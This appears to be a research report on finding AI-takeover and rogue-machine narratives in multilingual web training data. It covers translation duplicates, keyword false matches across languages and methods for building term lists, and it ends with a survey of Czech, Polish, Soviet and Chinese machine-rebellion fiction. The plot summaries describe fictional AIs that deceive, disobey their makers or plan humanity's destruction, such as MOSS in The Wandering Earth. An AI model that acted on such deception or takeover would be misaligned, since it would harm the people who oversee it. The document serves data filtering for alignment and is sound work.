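A page can also be filed under the right language and still contain a lot of text in another. In HPLT 3.0, on average, only 71.5% of the segments in a file were in the language of the document. Some of the rest must be identification errors on very short segments, but much of it really is in another language. The volunteers for CommonLID kept finding English in pages of other languages, including stock phrases such as "Related Articles" and "Post a Comment". When Penedo and colleagues listed the most common words in each language, even Wikipedia contained so much English in some languages that English words made the list.

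English text left on non-English pages can produce false matches. A Japanese recipe page with an English headline about killer robots in its sidebar would contain both terms of a pair on the keyword list. Such stray text is common. The Japanese readers of HPLT 3.0 found menus, stray headings, cut-off text or similar faults in 47% to 61% of the documents. A developer who ran the unchanged English list over Japanese pages would get some matches and could easily mistake them for evidence that the list works in Japanese.

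The smallest languages may have little text to search. Of the 1,868 language-script pairs in FineWeb2, only 203 have at least 10,000 documents, and 1,320 get more than half of their documents from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. HPLT 3.0 has up to 25 files in which more than half of the documents come from biblical sites. These files probably contain very few stories about rogue machines. They would still make poor control corpora, because a model trained on one would know very little beyond scripture. The lack of such stories would also reflect who had put text online in the language rather than which stories its speakers tell.

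### What the 57% is a share of

A page that is filed under the right language and contains no stray English may still have been translated from English. The most quoted figure on this comes from *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024). It measures something narrower than the version people often repeat, "57% of the web is machine-translated".

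Thompson and colleagues started from ccMatrix, a collection of sentence pairs from Common Crawl. Its makers had used a model called LASER to turn each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors even in different languages. They then paired sentences with similar vectors as translations. Thompson and colleagues joined pairs that shared a sentence into groups. For example, if "hello" is paired with the Spanish "hola" in one place and the Portuguese "olá" in another, all three go into one group. This gave them 6.4 billion different sentences in 2.2 billion groups, covering 90 languages.

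Of those 6.4 billion sentences, 57.1% belong to groups with three or more languages. The total includes only sentences for which the researchers had found a translation. The 57.1% includes human translations as well as machine translations, and it also includes originals, such as an English sentence that someone translated into French and German.

The share of all sentences with at least one translation is much lower, at 9.4% for English and 17.5% for French. If the 57.1% figure applied equally to French, about 10% of French sentences would belong to groups of three or more languages. Thompson and colleagues could calculate the overall share for only 54 of the 90 languages, because they had no total sentence counts for the smallest 36. Translated sentences in smaller languages tend to exist in more versions. On average, a translated sentence in one of the ten smallest languages belonged to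 a group of 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 for the ten largest.

The evidence that machines did the translating is indirect. Thompson and colleagues scored a million sentence pairs in each of eight language directions, using a model that doesn't need a human translation for comparison. Pairs from groups of two languages averaged 74.5, and pairs from groups of eight or more averaged 68.3. The larger groups scored lower in all eight directions. For French and German, they also compared sentences of similar length, and the gap remained. People who pay for careful translation usually want one or two languages, while a machine can translate into thirty at almost no extra cost, so we would expect lower quality in the large groups if machines produced most of them.

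This evidence is quite persuasive, but three things complicate it. Part of the drop could come from how sentences were grouped, since two sentences may end up in the same group because each resembles a third, even if they don't closely match each other. LASER also scores machine translations slightly higher than human ones, so the collection could contain too many machine translations. Common Crawl finds pages by following links, and pages often link to their own translations, so the crawl may contain a larger share of translated pages than the web as a whole.

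### Which English pages get translated in bulk

Thompson and colleagues had professional linguists sort 10,000 of the English sentences by topic. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of sentences found in two languages and 40.1% of those found in eight or more. The researchers searched the web for 100 of these heavily translated sentences, and most came from articles that had required little effort or expertise, on topics such as being taken more seriously at work, deciding to be happy, or six tips for new boat owners. The articles showed no sign of having been translated into English. The researchers think someone wrote them cheaply in English to earn advertising money, then had a machine translate them into as many languages as possible to earn more.

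Books, arts and entertainment, by contrast, fell from 8.0% of sentences in the smallest groups to 5.4% in the largest, and news fell from 12.2% to 9.5%. A review of a novel about a rogue computer is therefore less typical of mass translation than an article titled "Seven signs that robots will take your job". If the same pattern holds for AI, the machine-translated part of a small language's file would contain shallow AI-risk text more often than stories. Nobody knows yet whether it does, because the study's crawls date from December 2017 to February 2020, when far fewer people were writing such articles.

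### Translation by language models

Those dates also mean the study came too early to include translations by today's language models. A website owner can now get fluent text in dozens of languages cheaply, so the share of translated pages may well have risen. This fluency also weakens the study's method, which relies on machine translations being noticeably worse.

Fluent speakers who read documents from HPLT 3.0 provide a more recent but much cruder measure. They marked a document as unnatural if it contained very obvious machine translation, lists of words aimed at search engines, or a lot of boilerplate. They marked 2–5% of documents in Russian, 10–21% in French and 13–23% in Japanese. The translations can't be separated from the rest, and the readers would have missed good ones. The readers also disagreed widely about what was natural, with one Czech reader marking 34% of documents as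 unnatural and another marking 1%.

Developers are also adding translated text themselves. Oepen and colleagues took about 28 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational English web pages, and machine-translated them into 36 languages and language variants. They did the same with 100 billion tokens from another English collection, Nemotron-CC. The translations total about 3.3 trillion tokens, compared with 4.9 trillion in all of FineWeb2. The team published them separately from the crawl, with labels, so their origin is clear. But a developer who trains on them will have up to 36 copies of any essay on AI takeover in the English sample. Filtering the English before translating it would be much easier than finding all the copies afterwards.

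### One article in thirty languages

Suppose an English website publishes an article about a computer that seizes control of a power grid, and a plug-in translates it into 29 other languages. A crawler collects all 30 versions, and deduplication keeps them all because each goes into a different file. A detector that works perfectly in every language will then report 30 takeover narratives.

Whether this is a mistake depends on the question. Someone cleaning a training set needs to find and remove all 30 documents, but someone studying how often Hungarian or Vietnamese writers imagine machines seizing power should not count the article at all. A report should therefore give both the number of documents and the number of distinct texts, and state how the collection handled copies in the same language. For most languages, Oepen and colleagues removed near copies across all their crawls. For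 English, Russian and Chinese, they removed them only within each crawl, because the full comparison would have taken too much computation. A Russian article that appears in several crawls could therefore remain several times, while a Japanese one would appear once.

Translation also changes which texts a detector finds. Names such as Skynet and abbreviations such as AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually pass through a machine translator unchanged, at least between languages with the same alphabet. Other terms are translated less predictably. "Alignment" in the AI sense, for example, has several possible translations in Polish, one of which is the word for levelling a floor. A list of names would therefore catch many translated pages about famous films but could miss a translated essay that never mentions a film. A developer who creates a Polish keyword list by machine-translating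 the English one may reproduce the odd word choices found in machine-translated pages. The list would then find translated English more easily than text originally written in Polish, and a test set made by translation would hide the problem.

Some of this text is translated with care. People who worry about AI have reason to want readers outside English-speaking countries, and a language model can translate a long essay for a few dollars per language. Advertising sites produce far more text, but these translations are the documents a detector is meant to find. In a language with little native writing on the subject, a handful of translated essays could make up a noticeable share of the detector's results.

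### Recognising and grouping translated pages

The simplest clue that two pages are translations of each other is their web addresses. On many sites, the addresses of a page's different language versions differ only in a language code, such as "/en/" or "/tr/". CCAligned, one of the collections that Kreutzer and colleagues audited, matched pages this way, and human checks in six languages found that over 90% of the matches were right. But the audit found that only 29% of its sentence pairs were acceptable, averaged over 65 languages, because many of the sentences were mistranslated or weren't language at all. These errors matter less for counting, since a bad translation of a takeover story still comes from the same original.

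Page code can also show that a page was translated. The makers of ParaCrawl, a collection of translated sentences, told Thompson and colleagues that simple rules for spotting common translation plug-ins removed most of what they had collected in small languages that the popular translators support. The published crawls contain only extracted text, so anyone using such rules would need to return to the original archives. They could do this for the flagged documents alone, which would take far less work than reprocessing the whole crawl.

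Where neither clue is available, a program can compare meanings. Oepen and colleagues translated sentences from 28 European languages into rough English and used the translations to match whole documents. Their published results link about 230 million documents across 406 language pairs. A researcher could check whether they pair a flagged Finnish page with an English one. A match would show that the two pages belong together, but not which came first.

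Matching by meaning can also link texts that are similar but aren't translations of each other. In WikiMatrix, a collection of sentence pairs from Wikipedia, Kreutzer and colleagues found that about two thirds of the pairs were wrong, on average across 20 languages. One pair matched an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK with a Dutch sentence naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. Plot summaries carry the same risk, because a Korean and a Brazilian fan who each describe *The Terminator* will write many similar sentences without translating each other. Requiring several sentences to match in the same order would reduce such errors.

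The last option is to judge a page by its style, without comparing it to an original. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026) tested this on single sentences in English, Spanish, Swahili and Afrikaans. It asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 whether a person or a machine had translated each one. The models mostly took fluent text to be human, and they caught only 14–30% of the machine translations in English. In Spanish they caught 56–60%, but this fell to 25–41% when the prompt included six worked examples.

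Smaller models trained for the task did better, especially with passages of up to 300 tokens. On English medical text, one of them caught 99% of passages translated by the systems it had trained on and 93% of those translated by three other systems. Its overall score on the same text implies that it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the human translations. If one page in five in a crawl were machine-translated, and the detector made the same errors there, about half of the pages it flagged would be false alarms. Results also varied a lot between models and types of text. When given passages, the other trained model caught 88% of the worst translations but only 55% of the best, so it would probably miss many translations by current language models.

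Every text in these tests was also a translation, by either a person or a machine, so the tests leave out the comparison that matters most for counting stories, which is between translations and original writing. A researcher who wants to know what Swahili speakers write about machines has to separate both kinds of translation from text first written in Swahili, but these tests would class a professional translation of an American novel as human. Web addresses and matched documents are therefore probably a better basis for grouping texts than style, though a style detector could flag texts for closer checking. None of these methods will identify a Swahili speaker's own retelling of *The Terminator*, which is original writing about an imported story.

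## Why do keyword lists fail when the language changes?

A keyword list matches strings of characters, and the same string can be a different word in another language. The list can therefore flag a page that has nothing to do with AI. It can also miss a page about machines seizing power if the page uses words that aren't on the list. Both errors are easy to see in French, because it shares an alphabet and thousands of spellings with English.

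### The English list on a French page

Tice and colleagues' English keyword list includes "transformer", and a single occurrence flags a page. In French, "transformer" is the ordinary verb "to transform", so the program would flag a recipe for transforming stale bread into pudding or a planning notice about transforming a barn into a house.

Other terms flag a page only in pairs. The English list includes "ai" as a term for an intelligent machine and "extinction" as an existential-risk term. In French, "ai" means "have", and "extinction" is spelled the same as in English. The list therefore flags a page that contains "J'ai lu un article sur l'extinction des dinosaures" ("I read an article on the extinction of the dinosaurs") or "J'ai une extinction de voix" ("I've lost my voice").

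Suppose a French magazine prints a short story called "La révolte des machines", in which an "intelligence artificielle" locks its engineers in a bunker and takes over the army. "Artificial intelligence" does not match the French term, which reverses the word order and spells one of the words differently. "Revolt" does not match "révolte", and the usual French abbreviation is IA rather than AI. The program will leave the story unmarked unless the text contains a few keywords that are spelled the same in both languages.

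A long French text will probably contain such words by chance. A first-person novel may use "j'ai" hundreds of times, and a single "extinction" then completes a pair. If the novel is about a machine revolt, the program marks it correctly but for the wrong reason, which can make a useless list look good in a test. A list that flags 70% of all French novels, whatever their subject, will also flag about 70% of the takeover novels, and a researcher who measures only recall will report 70%. To see whether the list detects anything, the researcher has to compare how often it flags takeover stories with how often it flags other French texts of about the same length.

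### The assumptions behind the French example

Tice and colleagues do not say whether their program matches terms only as whole words. The list of terms would settle this, but Geodesic Research's *Alignment Pretraining Model Suite*, the page for their released models, provides the synthetic documents and test questions without the list.

The program must require some kind of word boundary, at least for short terms, because the list flagged only 9.30% of the English pretraining data. If the program accepted matches inside longer words, it would find "ai" in "said", "again" and "email", and therefore on almost every long English page. Any of the 336 terms that can complete a pair, such as "dangerous" or "goals", would then be enough to flag the page, and the share flagged would be far higher.

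Most search tools place a word boundary wherever a letter or digit meets another kind of character, such as a space or an apostrophe. The apostrophe in "J'ai" ("I have") therefore makes "ai" a separate word, which matches the keyword "ai". The French verb "transformer" ("to transform") also matches the English keyword "transformer", but "transformera" ("will transform") does not. A program that split text only at spaces would treat "J'ai" as one word and miss it, but would still flag "transformer".

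The word "transformer" needs one more check. The plural, "Transformers", was among the twenty terms that most often triggered the filter, and a list with only the plural would spare the French verb. But Tice and colleagues print the singular as an example of a listed term, so the French example holds. (The plural is also the title of a series of films about robots that turn into cars, which may account for some of the English matches.)

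The problem arises when someone reuses the list on a crawl that contains other languages. It is not a fault in the original experiment, which used only English text.

### Short words and abbreviations

In Italian, "ai" means "to the", in Romanian it means "you have", and in Vietnamese it means "who". A page in one of these languages will almost always contain the first half of a pair, but the second half must be an English word or look like one. Italian gamers complete the pair when they write "ai fan di *Resident Evil*" ("to fans of *Resident Evil*"), since "evil" is a listed adjective. Stray English in menus and sidebars can also complete it.

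Turkish text can match a keyword pair without containing any English. One of the most frequent triggers in the English data was "MI" together with "risk". In Turkish, "mi" is a separate word that turns a statement into a question, and "risk" has the same spelling and meaning as in English. "Bu bir risk mi?" ("Is this a risk?") therefore matches the pair, whatever the subject. In Albanian, "më i miri" ("the best") contains the name MIRI if the program ignores capitals, and that name alone is enough to flag a page.

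The abbreviation for "artificial intelligence" varies by language. German and Norwegian use KI, while French, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian use IA, Russian uses ИИ and Turkish uses YZ. Many writers in these languages also use the English abbreviation, so a list that replaces "AI" with the local one will miss some texts. A Romanian list has to keep "AI" for the same reason, even though the same string is a common Romanian verb. Matching "AI" only in capitals would help, except in headlines written entirely in capitals.

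Local abbreviations for AI can have other meanings. In Dutch, "KI" can stand for "kunstmatige intelligentie" (artificial intelligence) or "kunstmatige inseminatie" (artificial insemination), and a farming magazine is far more likely to mean insemination. "IA", the abbreviation in Spanish and French, is also spelled like the Indonesian word for "he" or "she". Checking Indonesian pages against only an Indonesian list avoids this problem, but a developer who merges all the lists and applies them to every page will flag many pronouns.

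### Endings, compounds and missing spaces

English nouns change very little, so a list can include both "robot" and "robots". A Finnish noun has about fifteen cases, and its stem can also change: "robotti" (robot) becomes "robotin" (of the robot) and "robotit" (robots), neither of which contains the dictionary form. Arabic attaches some short words to the front of the next word. "Artificial intelligence" is الذكاء الاصطناعي, but "for artificial intelligence" is للذكاء الاصطناعي, which drops the first letter of the original phrase.

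A list maker can handle endings by searching for the part of the word that stays the same. In Polish, the stem "robot" would find the case forms "robotem" and "robotów", but also "robota", an everyday word for work. Even the exact form "roboty" can mean either "robots" or "works", as in "roboty budowlane" (construction works). A search for pages about dangerous robots could therefore return a tender notice for dangerous building work.

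German joins words together, so a program that looks for "Roboter" and "Aufstand" as whole words will miss "Roboteraufstand" (robot uprising). Dropping the whole-word rule fixes this, but then the abbreviation "KI" (AI) also matches the start of "Kind" (child), "Kirche" (church) and "Kilometer". The same happens in Russian, where ИИ (AI) would match the last two letters of России, a very common form of the country's name. A workable German or Russian list therefore needs a separate rule for each term, with strict boundaries for abbreviations and looser ones for long words.

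Japanese, Chinese and Thai do not put spaces between words, so a word-boundary rule written for English can fail. Python's standard word-boundary pattern treats Japanese characters as letters, so a search for "AI" as a whole word finds nothing in "AIは危険だ" ("AI is dangerous"), where another letter follows the "I". The search would return very few Japanese pages about AI, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that people in Japan rarely write about it.

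Some tools have an older setting that counts only unaccented Latin letters, digits and the underscore as parts of words. This setting makes the Japanese search work. But the Russian search for ИИ finds nothing, because the setting doesn't count either letter as part of a word and the tool therefore never finds a boundary next to them.

A search that ignores word boundaries can match characters from two adjacent words. A Japanese search for Kyoto (京都) also finds the official name of Tokyo (東京都), which contains the same two characters. The usual solution is a segmenter, which splits the text into words before the search. Segmenters also make mistakes, especially with new terms and the names of fictional computers, which their dictionaries may lack.

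Finally, the same term can be written in several ways within one language. Writers in mainland China call artificial intelligence 人工智能, while writers in Taiwan usually call it 人工智慧, so converting between simplified and traditional characters does not turn one into the other. Turkish writers use both "yapay zekâ" and "yapay zeka", with and without the accent. Computers can also store an accented letter in two ways that look identical on screen, and a program will treat them as different strings unless it first converts them to the same form.

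### Names that change and names that mean something else

An English keyword list would miss even a name as distinctive as "Skynet" when it is written as Скайнет in Russian, スカイネット in Japanese or 스카이넷 in Korean. It would often find "OpenAI", which many Russian and Japanese writers leave in Latin letters. On Russian pages, the list would therefore be much better at finding recent company news than stories, and a researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that Russians write about AI mainly as a business.

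Names can change even between languages with the same alphabet. In the French dub of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL 9000 is CARL 500. In Brazil, the first *Terminator* film is *O Exterminador do Futuro* ("The Exterminator of the Future"). A French keyword list with only "HAL" would therefore be incomplete, as would a Brazilian list with only "Terminator". Polish also adds case endings to names, so "Skynet" becomes "Skynetem" after the word for "with".

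The Chinese name for Skynet shows the opposite problem. 天网, literally "sky net" or "heaven's net", is also the name of a Chinese police surveillance programme. Since 2015, China has also run an anti-corruption campaign called 天网行动 (Operation Sky Net), which pursues officials who have fled abroad. Crime reporters often use an old saying, 天网恢恢, which means that heaven's net is so wide that no wrongdoer escapes. If 天网 alone could flag a page, as "Skynet" can in English, the detector would collect a lot of crime news. It would also flag articles about surveillance cameras, but some of those discuss AI and its dangers, so removing the term would lose some relevant pages.

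Japanese has a similar case. アイロボット is the Japanese spelling of iRobot, the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners. The Japanese title of the film *I, Robot*, in which a computer tries to take control of humanity, is the same string with a comma added.

### Set phrases for machine rebellion

Many languages have a stock phrase for machines rising up, which a keyword list translated word by word may miss. The third *Terminator* film, *Rise of the Machines* (2003), is a convenient source of examples because distributors in many countries chose a local phrase for the subtitle.

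| Language | Phrase | Literal meaning | Evidence of use | Joking or unrelated use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | восстание машин | uprising of the machines | *Terminator 3* title | Jokes about faulty gadgets; машина is also an everyday word for a car |
| Polish | bunt maszyn | revolt of the machines | *Terminator 3* title | "Bunt" alone is German for "colourful" |
| German | Rebellion der Maschinen | rebellion of the machines | *Terminator 3* title | "Maschine" can also mean an aircraft or a motorcycle |
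| French | la révolte des machines | the revolt of the machines | Title of a 1921 film script by Romain Rolland | "Machine" can also mean a load of washing |
| Spanish | la rebelión de las máquinas | the rebellion of the machines | *Terminator 3* title | Calling a person "una máquina" is praise |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | a rebelião das máquinas | the rebellion of the machines | *Terminator 3* title | A close variant, "a revolta das máquinas", is in the title of a family comedy |
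| Italian | le macchine ribelli | the rebel machines | *Terminator 3* title | "Macchina" is the everyday word for a car |
| Hungarian | a gépek lázadása | the revolt of the machines | *Terminator 3* title | "Gép" can also mean a computer or an aircraft |
| Finnish | koneiden kapina | rebellion of the machines | *Terminator 3* title | Kone is also a company that makes lifts |
| Turkish | makinelerin yükselişi | the rise of the machines | *Terminator 3* title | "Yükseliş" is also a rise in prices |
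| Japanese | ロボットの反乱 | revolt of the robots | Descriptions of the plot of the Czech play *R.U.R.* | 反乱 is the ordinary word for an armed rebellion |

A film title is good evidence that a phrase is in circulation, but many matches will then come from television schedules and shops selling DVDs. Jokes also cause false matches, as when a Russian writes восстание машин above a photograph of a vacuum cleaner stuck under a sofa. These phrases would work better paired with a second term than used alone to flag a page.

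The phrases also vary within a language. The same film's subtitle uses "ascensão" (rise) in Portugal and "rebelião" in Brazil. The Korean distributor spelled out the sound of the English subtitle in Korean letters instead of translating it, so a list of Korean words for "machine" and "revolt" would miss it. The first word of the Russian phrase changes with its role in the sentence, to восстания, восстанию or восстанием, so a search for the dictionary form finds only some uses.

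Other phrases don't mention a machine. A German columnist who thinks AI developers have lost control may write "die Geister, die ich rief" ("the spirits that I summoned"), a phrase from Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice whose enchanted broom won't stop fetching water. In Hebrew, people say that the golem has risen against its maker (הגולם קם על יוצרו), a reference to the clay servant of Jewish legend. Spanish has "cría cuervos y te sacarán los ojos" ("raise ravens and they'll peck out your eyes"), and Turkish has almost the same proverb about a crow. Chinese writers speak of raising a tiger and inviting disaster (养虎为患).

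Most uses of these sayings are about ungrateful children, political allies or business partners, not computers, so they would be useless as single keywords. But the German phrase on the same page as "KI" is a reasonable sign of AI-risk text, and a list translated from English would almost certainly lack it.

### What crude lists have removed before

Developers have already used word lists to remove obscene text from web crawls in many languages. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) describes how the English collection C4 left out every document that contained any word on a public list of "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". A single match was enough, so the filter would remove a long interview containing one swear word or a page about sexual health, but keep an abusive page that avoided the listed words.

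*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) tested this list and six other filters on English pages from August 2024. The study took five samples of about 103,000 documents each, found the named people in them and looked up each person's gender and origin. The bad-word list removed 4.2% of the sentences that mentioned Western women and 2.3% of those that mentioned Western men. For people with origins in former colonies, it removed 3% for women and 1.6% for men. A second word list with a similar aim, based on a database of hate speech, removed less than 1% for every group, with the largest share for women with colonial origins.

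These figures do not measure how many of the removed sentences were harmful. Some of the gap may be abuse aimed at women, which a filter is supposed to remove. The figures also cover only people well known enough to have a Wikipedia page. Even so, the bad-word list removed sentences about women nearly twice as often as sentences about men, which a developer would not expect if they thought it removed only obscenity.

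Google extended this kind of filtering to other languages when it built mC4. Its code requires a listed word to stand alone in most languages, but accepts a match anywhere in Japanese, Thai and Chinese text because those languages don't put spaces between words. This avoids missing listed words but also flags harmless words that contain them. In Chinese, for example, 性 means "sex" but is also the ending of 可能性 (possibility) and 重要性 (importance), so a list that included it would remove much of the serious writing in the language. The volunteers who compiled the public lists also wrote far more terms for some languages than for others, so the same filter is stricter in those languages.

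An AI list could distort a corpus in the same way. French speakers use "ai" with "I" to form the usual past tense of most verbs. A French filter that kept "ai" would mainly remove people's writing about their own lives, in diaries, interviews and forum posts. In Romanian, it would remove text that addresses a reader as "you". If a model trained on the filtered French text behaved differently from one trained on the original, the cause could be the missing takeover stories or the missing personal writing.

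Accidental removal did little harm when O'Brien and colleagues filtered English text for dangerous biology, but their terms were specialised. A French list that included "transformer", the ordinary verb for "to transform", would remove a larger and less predictable share of French text.

C4's bad-word filter is crude, but other researchers could study its effects because a version of the dataset without it is available. Anyone who filters another language for AI-risk text could also release a version without the filter, or at least publish the keyword list and the share of pages that each term flagged.

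### Building a list for another language

Direct translation is the easiest way to start, and it works for names and fixed technical terms. It does badly with single words, because a translator needs context to choose between meanings. "Goals" could become the Spanish "objetivos" (aims) or "goles" (in football). "Takeover" could become the German "Machtübernahme", which is also a standard word for the Nazis coming to power in 1933. A list that pairs it with "Maschinen" will flag histories of wartime industry. Translation also gives only one form of each verb, and the English list has 172 negative verbs, each of which may need a dozen forms in another language.

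A native speaker can fix much of this, for example by deleting "ai" from the French list and adding CARL 500. At two minutes a term, checking a translation of all 685 terms would take about 23 hours per language. Finding missing terms is harder. Someone who has never seen the French dub of *2001* won't add CARL 500, and people tend to forget common expressions until they see them in use. It helps to show the native speaker real matches as well as the list. Anyone who reads Chinese would notice the problem with 天网 after looking at twenty pages that contain it.

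Word vectors can suggest terms that are missing from a keyword list. A program learns them from a large body of text, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. A researcher who looked up the nearest Russian neighbours of ИИ ("AI") would probably find нейросеть ("neural network"), which Russians now use for chatbots and image generators in general. The neighbours also tend to include other case forms and common misspellings. But words can be close because they share a subject rather than a meaning, so the neighbours of "Skynet" may include actors and other films. A phrase such as восстание машин ("uprising of the machines") won't appear unless the program first learns to treat it as one unit.

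The remaining method is to mine terms from labelled documents. The researcher collects takeover narratives and other texts in the target language, then compares how often each term appears in the two sets. A simple score is the share of takeover texts that contain the term divided by the share of other texts that do. Suppose there are 1,000 French texts of each kind. If "transformer" appears in 120 of the takeover texts and 100 of the others, its score is 1.2, and it barely helps identify takeover texts. If "révolte des machines" appears in 60 takeover texts and 2 others, its score is 30. This method identifies bad terms as well as good ones, and it relies on how people write rather than on what a translator expects.

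The method can be circular. If the researcher found the takeover texts by searching for "Skynet", it will learn the vocabulary of *Terminator* fans. Some of the labelled texts therefore have to come from elsewhere, such as library catalogues or readers who know the local fiction. Bad terms are easier to remove. Dropping every term that is common on ordinary French pages, much as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology papers, would immediately eliminate "ai" and "transformer".

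Even a carefully made keyword list can have poor precision. Uniyal, Bashar and Nayak (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Classification approaches Enabling Topic Discovery for Multilingual Social Media Data*, studied a decade of tweets about hydrogen energy in English, Japanese, Hindi and Korean. They chose keywords from published research and expert advice, and collected 30.7 million tweets, or about 9.3 million after cleaning and removing duplicates. Three specialists labelled 5,000 of the English tweets and found about 45% irrelevant, although English had the most research to draw on and hydrogen energy is a much narrower subject than rogue machines. The study could not measure recall because it collected only tweets that contained a keyword.

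Uniyal and colleagues also offer some evidence on another approach, translating the documents into English and using the English detector unchanged. For AI-risk text, this would remove the false alarms described at the start. The translated French sentence about dinosaurs would contain "have" or "read" in place of "ai", and the verb "transformer" would become "transform" or "turn into".

They used trained classifiers rather than keyword lists, but faced the same choice of what to translate. When they translated the tweets into English, the classifier judged 80% of Japanese tweets, 86% of Korean and 91% of Hindi correctly. The figure for original English tweets was 98%. When they instead translated the labelled examples and trained a classifier for each language, the figures were 76% for Japanese, 91% for Korean and 78% for Hindi. Translating the tweets worked better for Japanese and Hindi,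 though the classifiers for each language also used different underlying models, which may explain some of the difference.

Translating every page of a large crawl would cost far more than searching it, but a researcher could translate a random sample, run the English list on the translations and the local list on the originals, and read the pages that only one list flags. Some of these mismatches would come from translation errors, and others from expressions missing from the local list. The researcher would also need to read some of the pages that neither list flags, because both would miss a story about a golem rising against its maker if it used no listed term for AI.

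## Which stories of machine rebellion are told in other languages?

People building a keyword list can only include vocabulary from stories they know about. The Global AI Narratives project, which the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge started in 2018, is a good place to find unfamiliar ones. Its researchers held eleven workshops around the world on how people in different regions imagine intelligent machines. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal then edited *Imagining AI* (2023), whose 25 chapters cover subjects from Italian cyberpunk comics to South Korean government policy.

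The project covered all kinds of portrayals of life with intelligent machines, so only some of its material is about rebellion. It also focused more on how stories influence people than on how often people tell them. *Imagining a Future with Intelligent Machines* (Dihal, Hollanek and colleagues, 2021) reports that two American films, *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*, have had a disproportionate effect on what people think AI is, but this doesn't show what share of Arabic or Polish web pages mention either film.

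The scholarship is more useful for showing what a detector might miss. Writers in all the traditions described below have imagined artificial creations turning on people, but many of the stories never mention AI, and some don't mention computers.

### Artificial workers and stubborn machines in Czech and Polish

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which an island factory sells artificial workers. The robots replace human labourers and soldiers across the world, then kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. Popular Science's *The first ‘robots’ were made of flesh and bone* reprints a speech in which their leader, Radius, says, "By gaining possession of the factory we have become masters of everything."

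The robots' rebellion stands for class revolt. The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* traces the word to *robota*, the forced labour of serfs, and describes the play as a critique of how mechanization dehumanizes people. Humanity is already dying out when the revolt begins, because people who no longer work have stopped having children.

A detector trained on English examples would probably rely on mentions of computers, programs and attempts to switch the machine off. *R.U.R.* has none of these, since its robots are made of artificial flesh. A search for the word "robot" would still find the play, but it would also find many language columns and quizzes that mention the plot in half a sentence to explain the word's origin.

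The Polish writer Stanisław Lem often made his rebels funny. In "Trurl's Machine", an inventor builds a thinking machine eight storeys high that insists two and two make seven. When he insults it, it tears itself from its foundations and hunts him into the mountains, demanding that he agree. This is a rogue-machine narrative, and readers can easily see the machine as a government that punishes people for stating facts. A Polish keyword list would need the word "maszyna" (machine), which also matches unrelated pages, such as those about sewing machines.

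In Lem's *Golem XIV*, the US military builds a computer to plan wars, but it loses interest in strategy and instead lectures scientists on the limits of the human mind. It disobeys its owners without attacking them or trying to rule them. A detector would still find many features of a takeover story, including a military supercomputer that is more intelligent than its makers and refuses orders.

### Crabs and schoolboys in Soviet fiction

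Aleksei Tolstoy reworked Čapek's plot in Russian in 1924 as *Revolt of the Machines*, with more emphasis on the workers' revolution. Later Soviet fiction included both hostile and comic machines, and the title of Anton Pervushin's chapter in *Imagining AI* includes the phrase "the Evil Robot and the Funny Robot".

Anatoly Dneprov's "Crabs on the Island" (1958) is about self-copying machines. An engineer called Cookling releases a small metal crab on an island with piles of metal, which it uses to build more crabs. He hopes to develop a weapon that will eat an enemy's tanks. Each generation of crabs changes slightly, and when the metal runs out, they start to take each other apart. The last crab left is enormous, and it kills Cookling because he has metal teeth.

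The crab doesn't hate its maker or want to rule anyone, and Dneprov blames the arms race and an inventor who never thought about what the machines would do next. Because the text is full of words for crabs, sand and metal, a Russian list of AI and robot terms could easily miss it. Adding "краб" (crab) to the list would also match seafood recipes. By contrast, Dneprov's "Suema" is about a self-improving electronic machine that decides to dissect its inventor to see how he works, and an English detector would probably recognise that plot in translation.

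The friendly machines were at least as well known. The Appendix's *Friendly Robots of the Soviet Union* (2014) describes a 1959 guidebook to a Moscow park in which an aluminium robot greets visitors and admits that it can't do much yet because it is controlled by radio. In the television musical *The Adventures of Elektronik* (1979), a robot boy escapes from a professor's laboratory and takes the place of a schoolboy who looks exactly like him. Grablevsky (2026) writes that people from the former Soviet Union still rewatch the musical during the winter holidays, and that its most Soviet trait is optimism about scientific progress. A classifier that saw only a one-line television listing might well flag it, because a robot escaping from a laboratory sounds like the start of a rogue-machine story.

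Some Soviet writers used machines to question the official view of history. A Bowdoin College course page describes Ilya Varshavsky's "Perpetual Motion" (1965) as a story in which class revolution repeats forever and always surprises those in power. A censor could let a story about machines pass more easily than one about Soviet workers. A detector faces a similar problem, because a story that is literally about machines can be an allegory about people. For a training set, the literal story probably matters more, since the model is trained on the text without the historical background.

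### Loyal liars and a ruling computer in China

In the English list, "deceives" is a warning sign when it appears with "robot". In Fei Dao's *The Robot Who Liked to Tell Tall Tales*, a king known for lying orders a robot soldier to become an even greater liar. *Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Contemporary Chinese Science Fiction* (Nummi, 2022) describes how the robot wanders the world collecting lies, falls into a black hole and bargains with death so that it can return and report to the king. The robot deceives almost everyone it meets but is completely loyal to the king. A detector would have to work out who ordered the robot to lie, and that order may be several thousand words away from the lies.

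Nummi also discusses Xia Jia's "Goodnight, Melancholy", in which a depressed academic lives with Lindy, an intelligent toy rabbit. Lindy is shy and must learn to trust her owner. The threatening machine imagery describes the human narrator, who compares herself to a broken wind-up machine and says she wants everything to end. A word matcher would find an intelligent machine and despair in the same text, although the rabbit is there to help.

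The films are closer to the stories an English detector is built to find. In *The Wandering Earth* (2019), people push the planet out of the solar system to escape a dying sun. When the plan seems to fail, MOSS, the computer on a space station, decides to save the station and its store of human embryos and abandon the Earth. It says it has never defected and is only carrying out the government's orders. In the prequel, *The Wandering Earth 2* (2023), MOSS turns out to have secretly arranged a series of disasters, and in a scene during the credits it says the best way to preserve human civilization is to destroy humanity.

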